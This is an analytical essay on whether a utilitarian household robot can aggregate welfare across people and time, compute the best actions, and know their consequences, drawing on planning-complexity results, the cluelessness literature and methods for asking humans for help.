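|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.854 |

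The robot can give each of them something worth 10 now or something worth 13.5 one step later. The smaller benefit scores 10 × 2 = 20 and the larger one scores 13.5 × 1.4 = 18.9, so the robot chooses the smaller one. If both options are two steps further away, the scores are 10 × 1.06 = 10.6 and 13.5 × 0.854 = 11.5, so the robot plans to wait for the larger one. Two steps later, the smaller benefit is available immediately. If the robot starts again from equal weights, it compares 20 with 18.9 and abandons its plan, although nothing unexpected has happened.

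Ana and Ben are each consistent. Ana always prefers the 13.5, which she values at 12.15 one step in advance, and Ben always prefers the 10. The reversal comes from adding their values, because Ben's share of the combined weight falls from a half at step 0 to under a quarter at step 2. As a result, the group is less patient about the near future than about the distant future.

Pitis gives an extreme example, an agent that values play at 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work at 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. Playing for ever is worth 1.00 and working for ever is worth 3.00, but the best plan is to play once and then work for ever, which is worth 3.20. The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it plays again, and it ends up playing for ever, which is the worst of the three plans.

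He proves that fixed weights cannot avoid the problem. Suppose two plans start with the same action, and the rest of the first plan is better than the rest of the second by $D_A$ for Ana and $D_B$ for Ben, as valued at the next step. Today the group values that advantage at $0.9\,w_A D_A + 0.5\,w_B D_B$. If the group has its own discount factor $\gamma$ and keeps the same weights tomorrow, the advantage must also equal $\gamma(w_A D_A + w_B D_B)$. The two expressions agree for all values of $D_A$ and $D_B$ only if $\gamma$ is both 0.9 and 0.5.

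The theorem assumes that each person and the group obey the expected-utility axioms with shared probabilities, and that none of them changes preference between plans merely because time has passed. The group must be indifferent whenever every member is, each member's preferences must make some difference, and the method must work for any combination of individual preferences. There must be at least three policies, none a random mixture of the other two. The group's preferences may depend on the present state but not on how that state came about. If everyone has the same discount factor, ordinary rewards are enough.

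Dropping the last assumption solves the problem. At each step, the robot multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and divides the result by the group's. If the group's factor is 0.9, Ana's weight stays at 1 while Ben's falls to 0.56 and then 0.31. At step 2 the smaller benefit scores 13.1 and the larger one 14.2, so the robot keeps to its plan. The rewards are now non-Markovian, meaning they depend on history, but the robot needs to remember only one extra number per person.

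The drawback is that Ben's weight shrinks at every step, to 0.003 after ten. On the first day he cared little about the tenth, but when it arrives he cares about it as much as he once did about the first. Pitis recognises the problem and suggests "historical discounting", in which the robot blends the weights it has carried forward with fresh ones at every step. In his numerical test, the agent's tastes change over the first ten steps from frequent to occasional play. If nothing is carried forward, the first day's decision-maker gets a value of 2.635 out of a possible 3.2. If 98% is carried forward, the value rises to 3.198, but the agent then works for 50 steps before it acts on its new tastes. The test does not settle how much the past should count, which is a moral question.

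Sidgwick's position offers another way to avoid the theorem's conflict. If the robot adds up welfare rather than preferences, Ben's impatience is no reason to give his welfare tomorrow less weight. The robot would then discount only for the chance that the benefit never arrives. That chance could be the same for both people, in which case the conflict doesn't arise. Pitis raises the possibility of an "objective" time preference but leaves it open. With no discounting, the robot always waits for the 13.5. Ben would always take the 10, and he may reasonably ask why the robot should overrule him in his own kitchen.

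### People who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which they don't. A robot has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the color, but a robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities would not follow it.

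*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the general rule. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. To follow such a policy, the robot must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and must multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the robot sees that the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.9 and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 27, and splitting it scores 20.

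The proof assumes a finite number of steps and a robot that remembers everything and can choose between policies at random at the start. It also assumes that the people know the policy and each other's beliefs, and still disagree. Their utilities need not be sums over time. If their beliefs match, the weights stay constant and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

The result has a serious flaw as a guide to welfare. Alice and Bob expect a total of 54 from the bet, but it always yields 30, and no division of the cake can yield more than 40. They agree to the bet only because at least one of them is wrong about the colour. Greaves reports a related objection to the Pareto condition by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who hold that we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. A utilitarian robot should therefore use its own best probabilities for everyone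 and split the cake. Critch instead aims to find terms on which people would agree to share a machine. He notes that Pareto optimality isn't sufficient even for that, because a robot that served only one of them would satisfy it.

### What a larger state can settle

Adding welfare over time is a less restrictive assumption than adding it across people. For any task with a last step, designers can in principle include the whole history in the state and give a single reward at the end, equal to whatever that history is worth. An MDP can then favour lives that improve, or penalise a robot that caused the emergency it dealt with. Often a summary of the history is enough. Pitis's and Critch's methods each need one number per person, which in Critch's measures how well that person's beliefs have predicted events.

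Designers cannot settle what a history is worth, who belongs in the sum, or whether Ben's impatience should count by adding more to the state. How to weigh Ana's welfare against Ben's is partly a factual question, since designers can find out how long a fall would keep him in pain and how much a dirty floor bothers her. If people agree on these facts but still disagree about the weights, somebody has to choose the weights.

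The weights may not need to be exact, and designers can check how much the robot's decision depends on them. In the kitchen, mopping straight away beats waiting only if Ana's welfare counts more than 11/6 (about 1.8) times as much as Ben's. Asking Ben first, and mopping only if he is staying out, is worth 4.2 to Ana and 1.8 to Ben, so it beats waiting whatever the weights. It also beats mopping straight away unless Ana's welfare counts more than about seven times as much as Ben's.

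## Can a robot compute the consequences it has modelled?

Once its designers have decided whose welfare counts and by how much, a robot still has to find the action with the highest total. Allen, Varner and Zinser objected in their 2000 article that no machine could work out all the consequences quickly enough, and Cloos's distinction between criterion and procedure did not answer that objection. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen recalled that he began work on the article with the technical question of whether anyone could compute theories such as Kant's or Bentham's.

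The objection concerns both what a robot can know and what it can calculate. To consider calculation alone, suppose the robot has a complete and correct model of everything its actions might lead to.

### How fast the problem grows

Suppose the model contains ten yes-or-no facts about each of three people, such as whether the person is asleep or in the kitchen. The home then has 2³⁰ possible states, or about a billion. Value iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process (MDP), updates every state in each round. If the robot has two actions and takes a microsecond to evaluate each, one round takes 36 minutes. With a discount factor of 0.9, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error, so reducing the error to a thousandth of its original size takes up to 66 rounds, or 39 hours.

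That might be acceptable for a policy that the robot computes once, before it starts work. But if a fourth person moves in, the number of states rises by a factor of 1,024, and the same calculation takes four and a half years.

A robot that can't see the whole state has a different problem. It needs a contingent plan, which gives an action for every series of observations it might make. With two actions and two possible observations, a three-step plan has to specify one action for the first step, two for the second and four for the third. That makes seven choices between two actions, so there are 2⁷ = 128 plans. For $|A|$ actions, $|O|$ observations and $h$ steps, the number of plans is

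$$|A|^{\,(|O|^h-1)/(|O|-1)}.$$

| Steps | Contingent plans | Decision points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 128 | 21 |
| 5 | 2.1 billion | 341 |
| 10 | about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ | 349,525 |

The middle column overstates the computation needed, because a sensible planner doesn't compare whole plans. It works backwards from the last step and, at each step, picks the best action for every history of actions and observations the robot might have by then. The last column counts those histories. With five steps there are 341, so the robot makes 341 comparisons between two actions without listing the two billion plans.

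The last column still grows exponentially, roughly quadrupling with each further step. A robot with ten actions and ten possible observations would have about 101 million decision points over five steps, and it would have to update its probabilities for the state of the home at each one.

### What computer scientists have proved

In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. MDPs are tractable when size is measured by the number of states. But each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of states, so the time grows exponentially with the number of facts.

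Writing the model more compactly does not remove this difficulty in general. Michael Littman proved in 1997 that deciding whether a good enough plan exists is EXPTIME-complete when the problem is described compactly and the agent can fully observe its uncertain world. Any method must therefore take exponential time in the worst case. If the plan may have only a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Every known method for these problems takes exponential time in the worst case.

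Partially observable MDPs (POMDPs) are harder even when the model lists every state. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving them is PSPACE-complete when the horizon is no longer than the number of states. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed that the problem is undecidable when the horizon has no limit, which means that no program can correctly determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy's value exceeds a given threshold.

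Discounting makes this last result less damaging. If no reward is larger than 10 and the discount factor is 0.9, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 1 in total, so the robot can ignore it and still come within 1 of the best value. But even with two actions and two observations, planning 44 steps ahead involves about 10²⁶ decision points, so the robot could compute an answer in principle but not in a useful amount of time.

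These results describe how the computation needed for the hardest cases grows with the size of the problem. They don't show that any particular home is a hard case, and a small problem can be easy even if its class is intractable. But for practical purposes they rule out a general method that quickly finds the best plan in every home a designer could describe, so Allen, Varner and Zinser were right about exact calculation. Robots usually use approximate methods instead, and how much well-being this loses is then what matters.

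### Using the structure of the home

Most facts in a home depend directly on only a few others. A table of the probabilities of moving from every state to every other would need 2⁶⁰ entries, or about 10¹⁸, for each action in the three-person home. If each of the 30 facts depends on only three facts from the previous moment, a dynamic decision network needs 30 × 2³ = 240 probabilities for each action. Engineers call this a factored model. It loses no accuracy as long as the dependencies it leaves out are absent from the home.

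A robot making a one-shot choice can also reduce the computation by scoring each person separately, because utilitarianism adds up the scores. It then goes through 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 combinations of facts instead of a billion. The robot needs the probability of each person's combinations, which is easy to find if the three people's conditions don't affect one another.

This saving disappears when the robot plans ahead. If it can attend to only one person at a time, whether it should go to Ana next depends on how Ben and the third person are doing, so the value of the whole situation isn't the sum of three separate values. This is a restless bandit problem, in which an agent must repeatedly choose which of several processes to attend to, and all of them can change whether or not they are chosen. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1994 that finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning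 at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, even when every process is deterministic. Deciding whether the best achievable reward is above zero is also PSPACE-hard, so no fast method can guarantee even a fixed percentage of the best reward unless every problem in PSPACE can be solved quickly.

Cloos groups outcomes by their attributes, which reduces the number of utilities that designers must supply but not the number of states. For five vital signs with ten levels each, the planner must still evaluate 100,000 states, because policy iteration computes a value for each one.

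### Sampling possible futures

A robot can simulate a sample of possible futures instead of considering every state. Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng published a simple version of this idea, called sparse sampling. The planner tries each action $C$ times in a simulator from the present state, then does the same from every state it reaches, down to a depth of $h$ steps. It averages the results of each action and works backwards to find the best first move. In total, it simulates about $(|A|C)^h$ futures, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With two actions, ten samples of each and five steps, that is 3.2 million, regardless of how many states the home has.

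Kearns and colleagues proved that, with enough samples and a deep enough search, the resulting policy's value can be made as close as desired to the best possible, provided that rewards are bounded and the planner discounts future rewards. The computation required no longer depends on the number of states, but it still grows exponentially with the number of steps the planner looks ahead. They also proved that no planner that learns about the world only through a simulator can avoid this exponential growth in general.

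Having enough samples matters most when harms are rare and serious. In the kitchen example, mopping straight away scores −5 only because of a 3% chance of a fall. A robot that simulates mopping ten times has a 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, chance of seeing no fall. If it sees none, it scores mopping at 10, the value of a clean floor, and mops. With 100 samples it still wrongly prefers mopping to waiting about 19% of the time, and with 1,000 samples about 2%.

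Designers can do better by making the simulated falls ten times as common and giving each a tenth of its usual weight. The average stays the same, but with ten samples the robot would favour mopping only about 15% of the time. Designers could also have the robot read the 3% directly from its tables, as the decision network does.

Rare events also make probabilities harder to estimate. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in an arbitrary Bayesian network, the kind of model behind the Utilibot's health predictions, is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as difficult as every yes-or-no problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". Paul Dagum and Michael Luby later showed that approximating these probabilities is also NP-hard in general, but becomes tractable if the network contains no extreme probabilities. Many household dangers,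 however, have probabilities close to zero.

How much error is acceptable depends on what the utilities mean. On Cloos's scale, death and perfect vital signs are 2,000 points apart, so a planner that guarantees a result within 10 points of the best could accept an additional 0.5% chance of death for someone who would otherwise be in perfect health. That risk would be intolerable if the robot took it every time it mopped, but it might be worth taking in an emergency if the alternative were to keep calculating.

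### Searching where it matters

Sparse sampling uses as much computation on obviously bad actions as on promising ones. Heuristic search avoids some of this waste. As Kolker and colleagues explain, it starts with an estimate of each state's value and improves the estimates only for states that the agent can reach from its starting point and that look valuable. If each of two actions has three possible results, five steps can lead to at most 6⁵ = 7,776 final states, even in a home with a billion possible states. The standard versions still find the best policy if the initial estimates are never too pessimistic, because an estimate that is too low can keep the planner from considering the best action.

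Their own planner belongs to this family, but the insulin problem they tested it on was small. Planners that don't compare moral theories had already handled far larger problems. In 2010 David Silver and Joel Veness described POMCP, which simulates many possible futures and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. They used it to play a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁵⁶ states, in which the player sees only part of the maze. A large number of states therefore need not stop a robot from choosing well. But a game has a fast, accurate simulator and frequent rewards, and a planner can lose thousands of games while its designers improve it.

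POMCP's choices approach the best ones as the number of simulations grows, but this guarantees little about a search that has to stop after a second. Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed in 2007 that the usual rule for deciding what to simulate next can take an extremely long time to find the best action if that action looks poor at first. In the kitchen, asking Ben about his plans loses a point at first, but the gain comes one step later, so a search would find it quickly. If the gain came only after a long series of steps that each looked slightly worse than the alternative, the search might not find it in time.

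### Planning a few steps at a time

A robot can also look only a few steps ahead, take the first action, and plan again from wherever it ends up. This keeps each calculation small and lets the robot correct for surprises. At the cut-off point it needs an estimate of what the rest of the future is worth. If those estimates are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$, the robot's long-run loss is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^h\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

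With a discount factor of 0.9 and errors of up to 10, looking five steps ahead guarantees a loss of no more than 118, and looking 20 steps ahead reduces this bound to 24. The actual loss may be much smaller, but designers who want a strong guarantee need either a long horizon or accurate estimates.

The earlier battery example shows what can happen without them. A robot that looks only two steps ahead and assigns no value to anything later helps now, then shuts down permanently and cannot plan again. It would recharge first if it looked three steps ahead, or if it used a rough estimate of the value of its state at the cut-off. If the designers valued a working robot with a low battery at 20, recharging would score 9 + 0.81 × 20 = 25.2 over two steps, compared with 10 for helping now.

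Before relying on a short horizon, designers should therefore identify the actions that the robot can't undo and give their results sensible values.

### Do other moral theories avoid the cost?

*On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) defines the condition that an action must satisfy under hedonism, consequentialism and deontology, and analyses how long each condition takes to check. Hedonism is less complex than the other two, which fall into equivalent complexity classes, so on this analysis a robot would gain no computational advantage by following duties instead of utilitarian planning.

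Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied how hard it is to judge an existing plan and reached a more varied result. They assume that the outcome of every action is certain, and score a plan by the total utility of the facts that hold at the end. A harm that ends before the plan does counts only if the designer adds a lasting fact to record it, such as "Ben has been in pain".

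Their deontological test gives each action a moral value of its own and permits a plan if none of its actions has a negative value. The robot reads through the plan once, so the test takes time proportional to the plan's length. Their utilitarian test permits a plan only if no reachable state has a higher utility than the plan's final state. Even for a two-step plan, the robot has to check that no other plan ends in a better state, which makes the problem PSPACE-complete.

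The deontological test is quick because the designers have already decided which kinds of action are wrong. It takes one step to rule out lying or pushing someone, but the test can't detect that mopping, which is harmless in itself, will make Ben fall.

A robot must predict outcomes to follow a duty not to cause harm. Lindner and colleagues say that a plan violates this duty if it ends in a harm that the agent could have avoided by skipping one or more of the plan's actions. Comparing the plan only with doing nothing can miss such a harm. Suppose the kitchen floor is already wet, and the robot dries it and then mops it. The floor would also have been wet if the robot had done nothing, but it would have been dry if the robot had skipped only the mopping, so the plan causes the harm of a wet floor.

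A 20-action plan has about a million (2²⁰) versions with some combination of actions left out. The test is co-NP-complete, meaning that a violation is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can always rule one out quickly. The test is probably easier than the utilitarian one, since the robot considers only shortened versions of its own plan. That advantage disappears if the duty also covers harm that the robot fails to prevent, as in Asimov's first law. The robot then has to search all the alternative plans for one that avoids the harm, much as a utilitarian robot does.

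Theories that depend on how other people will behave raise a further computational difficulty. A designer might want rules that give the highest total well-being if everyone follows them and that nobody would gain by breaking alone. Itzhak Gilboa and Eitan Zemel showed in 1989 that even deciding whether such rules can reach a given total is NP-hard.

Even the rule that takes the least computation requires the robot to recognise when it applies. To follow a rule against giving aspirin for a stroke, the robot has to estimate the probability of a stroke. A utilitarian robot has to make the same estimate before it can compare its options.

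## Can a robot know all the consequences that matter?

A robot could estimate the probability of a stroke perfectly and still harm the patient if its model treats all strokes alike. In matching utilitarianism with decision networks, Cloos sets aside the stipulation that an agent could, even in theory, account for the effects of all its options on everyone. This leaves three kinds of effect that the robot's total can misjudge or miss:

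- effects to which the model gives the wrong probability
- effects for which the model has no variable
- effects that arrive after the planning horizon.

### Aspirin for a stroke

The Utilibot would give a chewable aspirin to someone having a heart attack or a stroke, and Cloos counts this among its "non-threatening" actions. He writes that 160 to 325 mg greatly reduces the risk of "reinfarction" in a person having a stroke. Doctors mostly use that word for a second heart attack, and aspirin is standard first aid for heart attacks, so he may have applied heart attack advice to strokes.

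According to the American Heart Association, clots cause about 87% of strokes in the United States, and bleeding in or around the brain causes the other 13%. Aspirin makes blood clot less readily, so it may help with the first kind and worsen the second. The association advises people not to take aspirin during a stroke, because only a brain scan can show which kind they are having. The Utilibot's oxygen mask is also doubtful, because in 2020 the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the evidence behind first-aid guidelines, suggested not giving oxygen routinely for a suspected stroke.

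Suppose aspirin has a utility of +50 for a clot and −400 for a bleed. Its expected utility is

$$0.87 \times 50 + 0.13 \times (-400) = 43.5 - 52 = -8.5.$$

Withholding aspirin scores 0, so the robot should withhold it. But if the network has a single "stroke" variable, and its designers considered only clots, aspirin scores +50 and the robot gives it every time. The sample query in Cloos's paper has no variable for the type of stroke, and none of the facts it includes, such as high blood pressure and numbness, reliably distinguishes clots from bleeds.

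Planning further ahead with the same variables does not reveal the error. The planner can work through the ambulance, the hospital and the patient's recovery, but every branch starts from a table in which aspirin helps. The planner also has no reason to wait for a scan, which is worth nothing when the model omits the type of stroke, because no result could change the decision. If the model includes that variable, a scan is worth 43.5, because doctors can then give aspirin only to the 87% of patients with clots.

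A missing variable doesn't always produce a wrong score. If the designers had taken their figure from records of everyone who took aspirin at home for a stroke, the average would already include the bleeds, and the network would score aspirin at −8.5. Their mistake was to use results from one kind of stroke to fill in a table for all strokes. Even with the corrected figure, the network could not revise its choice after a scan.

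The decision is also close. With these utilities, aspirin does harm on average only if bleeds make up more than 11.1% of strokes, and if a bleed counted as −300, giving aspirin would score +4.5. The real harm of giving aspirin during a bleed is poorly known. Chen and colleagues pooled two large hospital trials in 2000 and found that about 800 patients with bleeds, enrolled by mistake, did roughly as well with aspirin as without it. These patients were too few to rule out a modest harm, and they were already in hospital.

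A network can include the type of stroke but assign it the wrong probability. If the designers put bleeds at 5%, aspirin scores 47.5 − 20 = +27.5. Figures that are right in one country can be wrong in another. Bleeds account for more than a third of strokes worldwide, and at a third, aspirin scores −100. Counting local cases corrects this kind of error without changing the variables.

A short planning horizon can leave out harm that builds up slowly. Suppose a robot plans one hour ahead and fetches things for an elderly woman. Each errand saves her effort worth 2, but walking less weakens her over the following months, a loss of 3. The robot scores each errand at +2, so it fetches everything. A one-year horizon would help only if the robot's model also had a variable for her strength.

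### Effects that reach into the far future

Designers could have avoided the aspirin mistake by asking a doctor, but there are other effects that no one can know. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that to show an action is a duty, one would have to know everything it will affect "throughout an infinite future", how good all those effects are, and the same for every alternative.

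Nobody can know all the consequences that matter, so Moore gave ethics the more limited task of finding the best of a few alternatives that people are likely to consider. He distinguished possible actions from those people can think of, and held that someone who overlooks the best action has still failed to do their duty. A robot that compares only the options in its decision node can fail in the same way if the best action is not among them.

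Even the humbler task assumes that far-future effects won't usually reverse the balance of the nearer ones. Moore suggested that an action's effects might fade as they spread out and mix with other causes, but he offered no proof. Without such a proof, he wrote, we have no rational ground for thinking one action even probably right and another wrong.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, finds it implausible that an act's effects fade over time. Someone who helps an old lady across the road changes the timing of both their journeys, which delays or advances other people by a few seconds. If one of those people conceives a child that day, the change in timing will probably affect which child is conceived. Everything that child does is then partly a result of the help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. A robot that stops Ben in the hall to ask about his plans could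 have similar effects.

James Lenman turned this into an objection to consequentialism in 2000. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his argument in steps. The foreseeable consequences of many actions are a tiny part of their actual consequences. If the right action is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether someone has acted rightly. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, because it changed who was born afterwards. But we can tell that he acted wrongly, so consequentialism must be false.

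One reply in the MIT OpenCourseWare notes is to count only the effects that an action causes in the everyday sense, which often excludes effects that depend on another person's voluntary act. This would exclude most of the distant future, but also much of what a household robot needs to consider. For example, the robot might not count harm to Ben if he chose to walk across the wet floor, or harm to someone who chose to eat fruit that the robot had sprayed with cleaner.

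A better reply is that unknown stakes don't reduce known ones, so a life is worth just as much even if other lives may also depend on what we do. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that shares its title with Lenman's article, adds that we can settle what matters before settling whether we can reliably track it. That seems right as a defence of the theory, but a designer still has to decide what the robot will track.

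Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that talk of the action with "the best consequences" presupposes facts about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. If chance plays a part in the world, there may be no such facts, and better sensors could not reveal them. Greaves assumes determinism, which would supply these facts, although she thinks dropping the assumption would not change her conclusions. A robot that maximises expected utility doesn't need these facts, only the probabilities of different outcomes.

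### Do the unknown effects cancel out?

Suppose asking Ben a question has a foreseeable benefit of 5 and 10,000 unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to be +1 or −1 and independent of the others. The unforeseeable effects will typically add up to about 80 in either direction rather than cancel, so asking turns out worse than not asking about 48% of the time. Greaves makes this point with the theory of random walks, in which the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps.

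The expected effects do cancel, because for every story in which asking Ben leads to a dictator in the next century, an equally plausible story has the same result follow from not asking him. Each unforeseeable effect therefore adds 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0 to the expected difference between asking and not asking, so asking remains 5 ahead. Greaves calls these simple cases and concludes that they are no problem for an agent that chooses by expected value.

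Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that I will take a single-coloured book from my shelf, the probability that it is red is a half when the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower when each colour is listed separately.

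Greaves accepts the unrestricted principle is false but thinks some restricted version must be true, because statistical reasoning in medicine depends on one. A patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for believing a doctor's interpretation of a test. Mason similarly argues in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) that we can't defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical rationality altogether.

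Burch-Brown's *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) uses statistics to argue that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we know little about any single act. In the example, if robots in 10,000 homes each ask one question, the known benefits total 50,000. The unforeseeable effects, if independent, typically add up to a net gain or loss of about 8,000. The practice of asking therefore almost certainly does good overall, even though any single question is almost as likely to do harm as good.

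This reasoning works only if the unknown effects are symmetrical. In what Greaves calls complex cases, there are substantial reasons to expect an action to have good long-term effects and different, equally substantial reasons to expect bad ones, and there is no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets to save children from malaria. Saving them also affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Because these arguments are not symmetrical, nothing justifies giving each side a probability of one half.

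A household robot could face a complex case too. By doing all the housework, it might prevent accidents and free up its owner's time, but it might also lead the owner to exercise less and relatives to visit less often. Greaves suggests representing this sort of uncertainty by a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. Suppose that doing all the housework is 5 better than doing half of it on one assignment, and 3 worse on another. She considers three rules:

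- A liberal rule forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every assignment, so it permits both.
- A restrictive rule forbids an option if some alternative is better on any assignment, so it permits neither.
- Under a third rule, it is indeterminate which option is permissible.

She thinks the third best describes why such choices feel uncomfortable, but a robot would still need a way to choose. Greaves adds that everyday decisions, such as which job to take or whether to give up caffeine, have the same structure, and most people make them without much distress. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem more widespread than she thinks.

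The aspirin error isn't a simple case, because the overlooked effects of giving a drug have no mirror image in the effects of withholding it. In *Cluelessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, DiGiovanni (2026) argues more generally that not knowing whether the consequences nobody has thought of are good or bad on balance doesn't make the good and bad ones symmetrical, and that discovering one should change our beliefs about the rest. The post quotes a reply that we would then have evidence about the direction of our errors, so we should correct for it. Designers can accept both points. If they discover that they overlooked a serious harm from aspirin, they should trust the scores of the robot's other treatments less until someone has checked them.

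### Is expected utility any easier to find?

Cloos uses expected utility partly to avoid requiring an agent to know what will actually happen. Feldman (2006), in *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility*, argues that using expected utility makes the agent's task harder. An agent needs to know the actual consequences of each alternative to find the one with the best result, but to find the one with the highest expected utility, it needs to know every possible outcome of each alternative, along with the outcome's value and probability.

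In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, Dr. Jill knows that treatment B will cure her patient with some side effects, an outcome with a utility of 75. One of treatments A and C will cure him completely (+100) and the other will kill him (−100), but she doesn't know which is which. A and C each have an expected utility of 0, so she should choose B.

Feldman replies that real doctors never face such a simple choice. He found a website listing at least 24,000 US prescription drugs, and pairs of them alone would give Dr. Jill about 288 million options. Each option has at least thousands of possible outcomes, because he defines an outcome as a complete way the world might turn out. In one, the patient recovers, feels affectionate towards his wife and fathers a child who becomes as bad as Hitler. Dr. Jill has not assigned a value or probability to this outcome. If she may use rough estimates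 instead, Feldman says, a defender of actual utility can equally well tell her to guess roughly which treatment will turn out best.

That last step doesn't follow. Dr. Jill knows that B won't turn out best, since either A or C will cure her patient without side effects. If she tried to guess the best treatment, she would choose between A and C, with an even chance of killing him. Even a very rough estimate of expected utility leads her to B.

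Greaves answers the rest of the objection by pointing out that an agent needs to know only the difference in expected value between two actions, not the full value of each. Dr. Jill can ignore the possible dictator unless one treatment makes that child more likely than another. This makes her task much smaller, but she still has to know which differences matter.

Dr. Jill would notice that she had no figure for a strange outcome. A robot never lacks a figure its calculation needs, because its tables are complete by construction and have no entry for anything the designers left out. It can always finish the calculation, but the result is the expected utility according to its model, which may be far from the expected utility given everything people know.

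Feldman thinks calculating expected utility can make sense in unusual circumstances, when there are only a few alternatives and their success rates and side effects are known. No other moral factors should be very important, there should be enough time, and no expert should be available. Mopping a floor comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Responding to a stroke doesn't, because minutes matter and the robot can phone the emergency services, so it should call them and follow their advice about aspirin.

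Taking advice in this way is compatible with caring about expected value. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* explains that DiGiovanni requires only a reason to think that a better-informed evaluator would rate one action above another. We can reach that verdict indirectly, for example from a dispatcher's advice, without calculating the values ourselves.

### Asking, holding back and adding variables

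Asking someone helps most when the robot can identify what it is unsure about. In *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren et al., 2023), a language model proposes several next steps and scores them. The robot keeps every step whose score passes a threshold, and asks a person if more than one remains. The researchers set the threshold using example tasks with known answers, so that the robot succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 85%. In simulations and on real robots, the method generally needed less human help than the alternatives tested.

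The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples. The list of steps always includes "an option not listed here", which lets the robot recognise when its own suggestions are inadequate. But a robot whose model predicts that aspirin always helps won't be unsure, so it won't ask. To find missing variables, it has to ask open questions, such as "Is there any reason not to give aspirin?", even when it is confident.

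While it waits for answers to its questions, a robot can protect people by changing only those features of its surroundings that its user has already said it may change. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) designed such an agent in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects*. It plans within these limits and picks a few questions that would most reduce how far its plan could fall short of the best permissible one. In simulations, its questions were better than those chosen by the best existing rule of thumb, and it found them faster than a more exhaustive search did.

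A robot may know that a carpet exists but not whether its owner minds it getting wet. A default against wetting carpets covers this gap in the robot's utilities, but it can't help if the robot's model leaves out the carpet. A default that covers missing variables has to be broader, such as a ban on giving any drug that doctors haven't approved for that emergency. This ban would stop the robot from giving aspirin where it could cause or worsen bleeding, even if nobody had thought of that risk. It could also stop a robot from giving aspirin for a heart attack, where delay does harm, so designers need to choose the default separately for each task.

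*Learning Structured Decision Problems with Unawareness* (Innes and Lascarides, 2019) describes an agent that learns a decision network from its own trials and from an expert's remarks. The agent may start unaware of facts or actions essential to the task. When the expert mentions something new, the agent adds it to the network and revises the links and probabilities, keeping what it can of its earlier learning.

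Innes and Lascarides proved that the agent eventually learns to act optimally, and it did so in both small and large simulated problems. It learned faster when it kept its earlier knowledge after a discovery than when it discarded that knowledge. In a companion paper they extended the method to Markov decision processes (MDPs). With such a method, a dispatcher could give the Utilibot its missing variable by saying "not if it's a bleed". But the proof assumes an expert who knows what is missing, and the agent may make many bad choices before it learns to act optimally. In a home, those choices would affect people.

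Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2021) use human supervision of a robot to find variables missing from its model. If a supervisor sometimes approves an action and sometimes stops it in situations the model treats as the same, the supervisor may be responding to something the model leaves out. Their method searches the robot's other data for a feature that explains the difference and adds it to the model. This improved the robot's predictions of when people would step in. The method can't find a feature that the robot has never recorded or that the supervisor doesn't notice.

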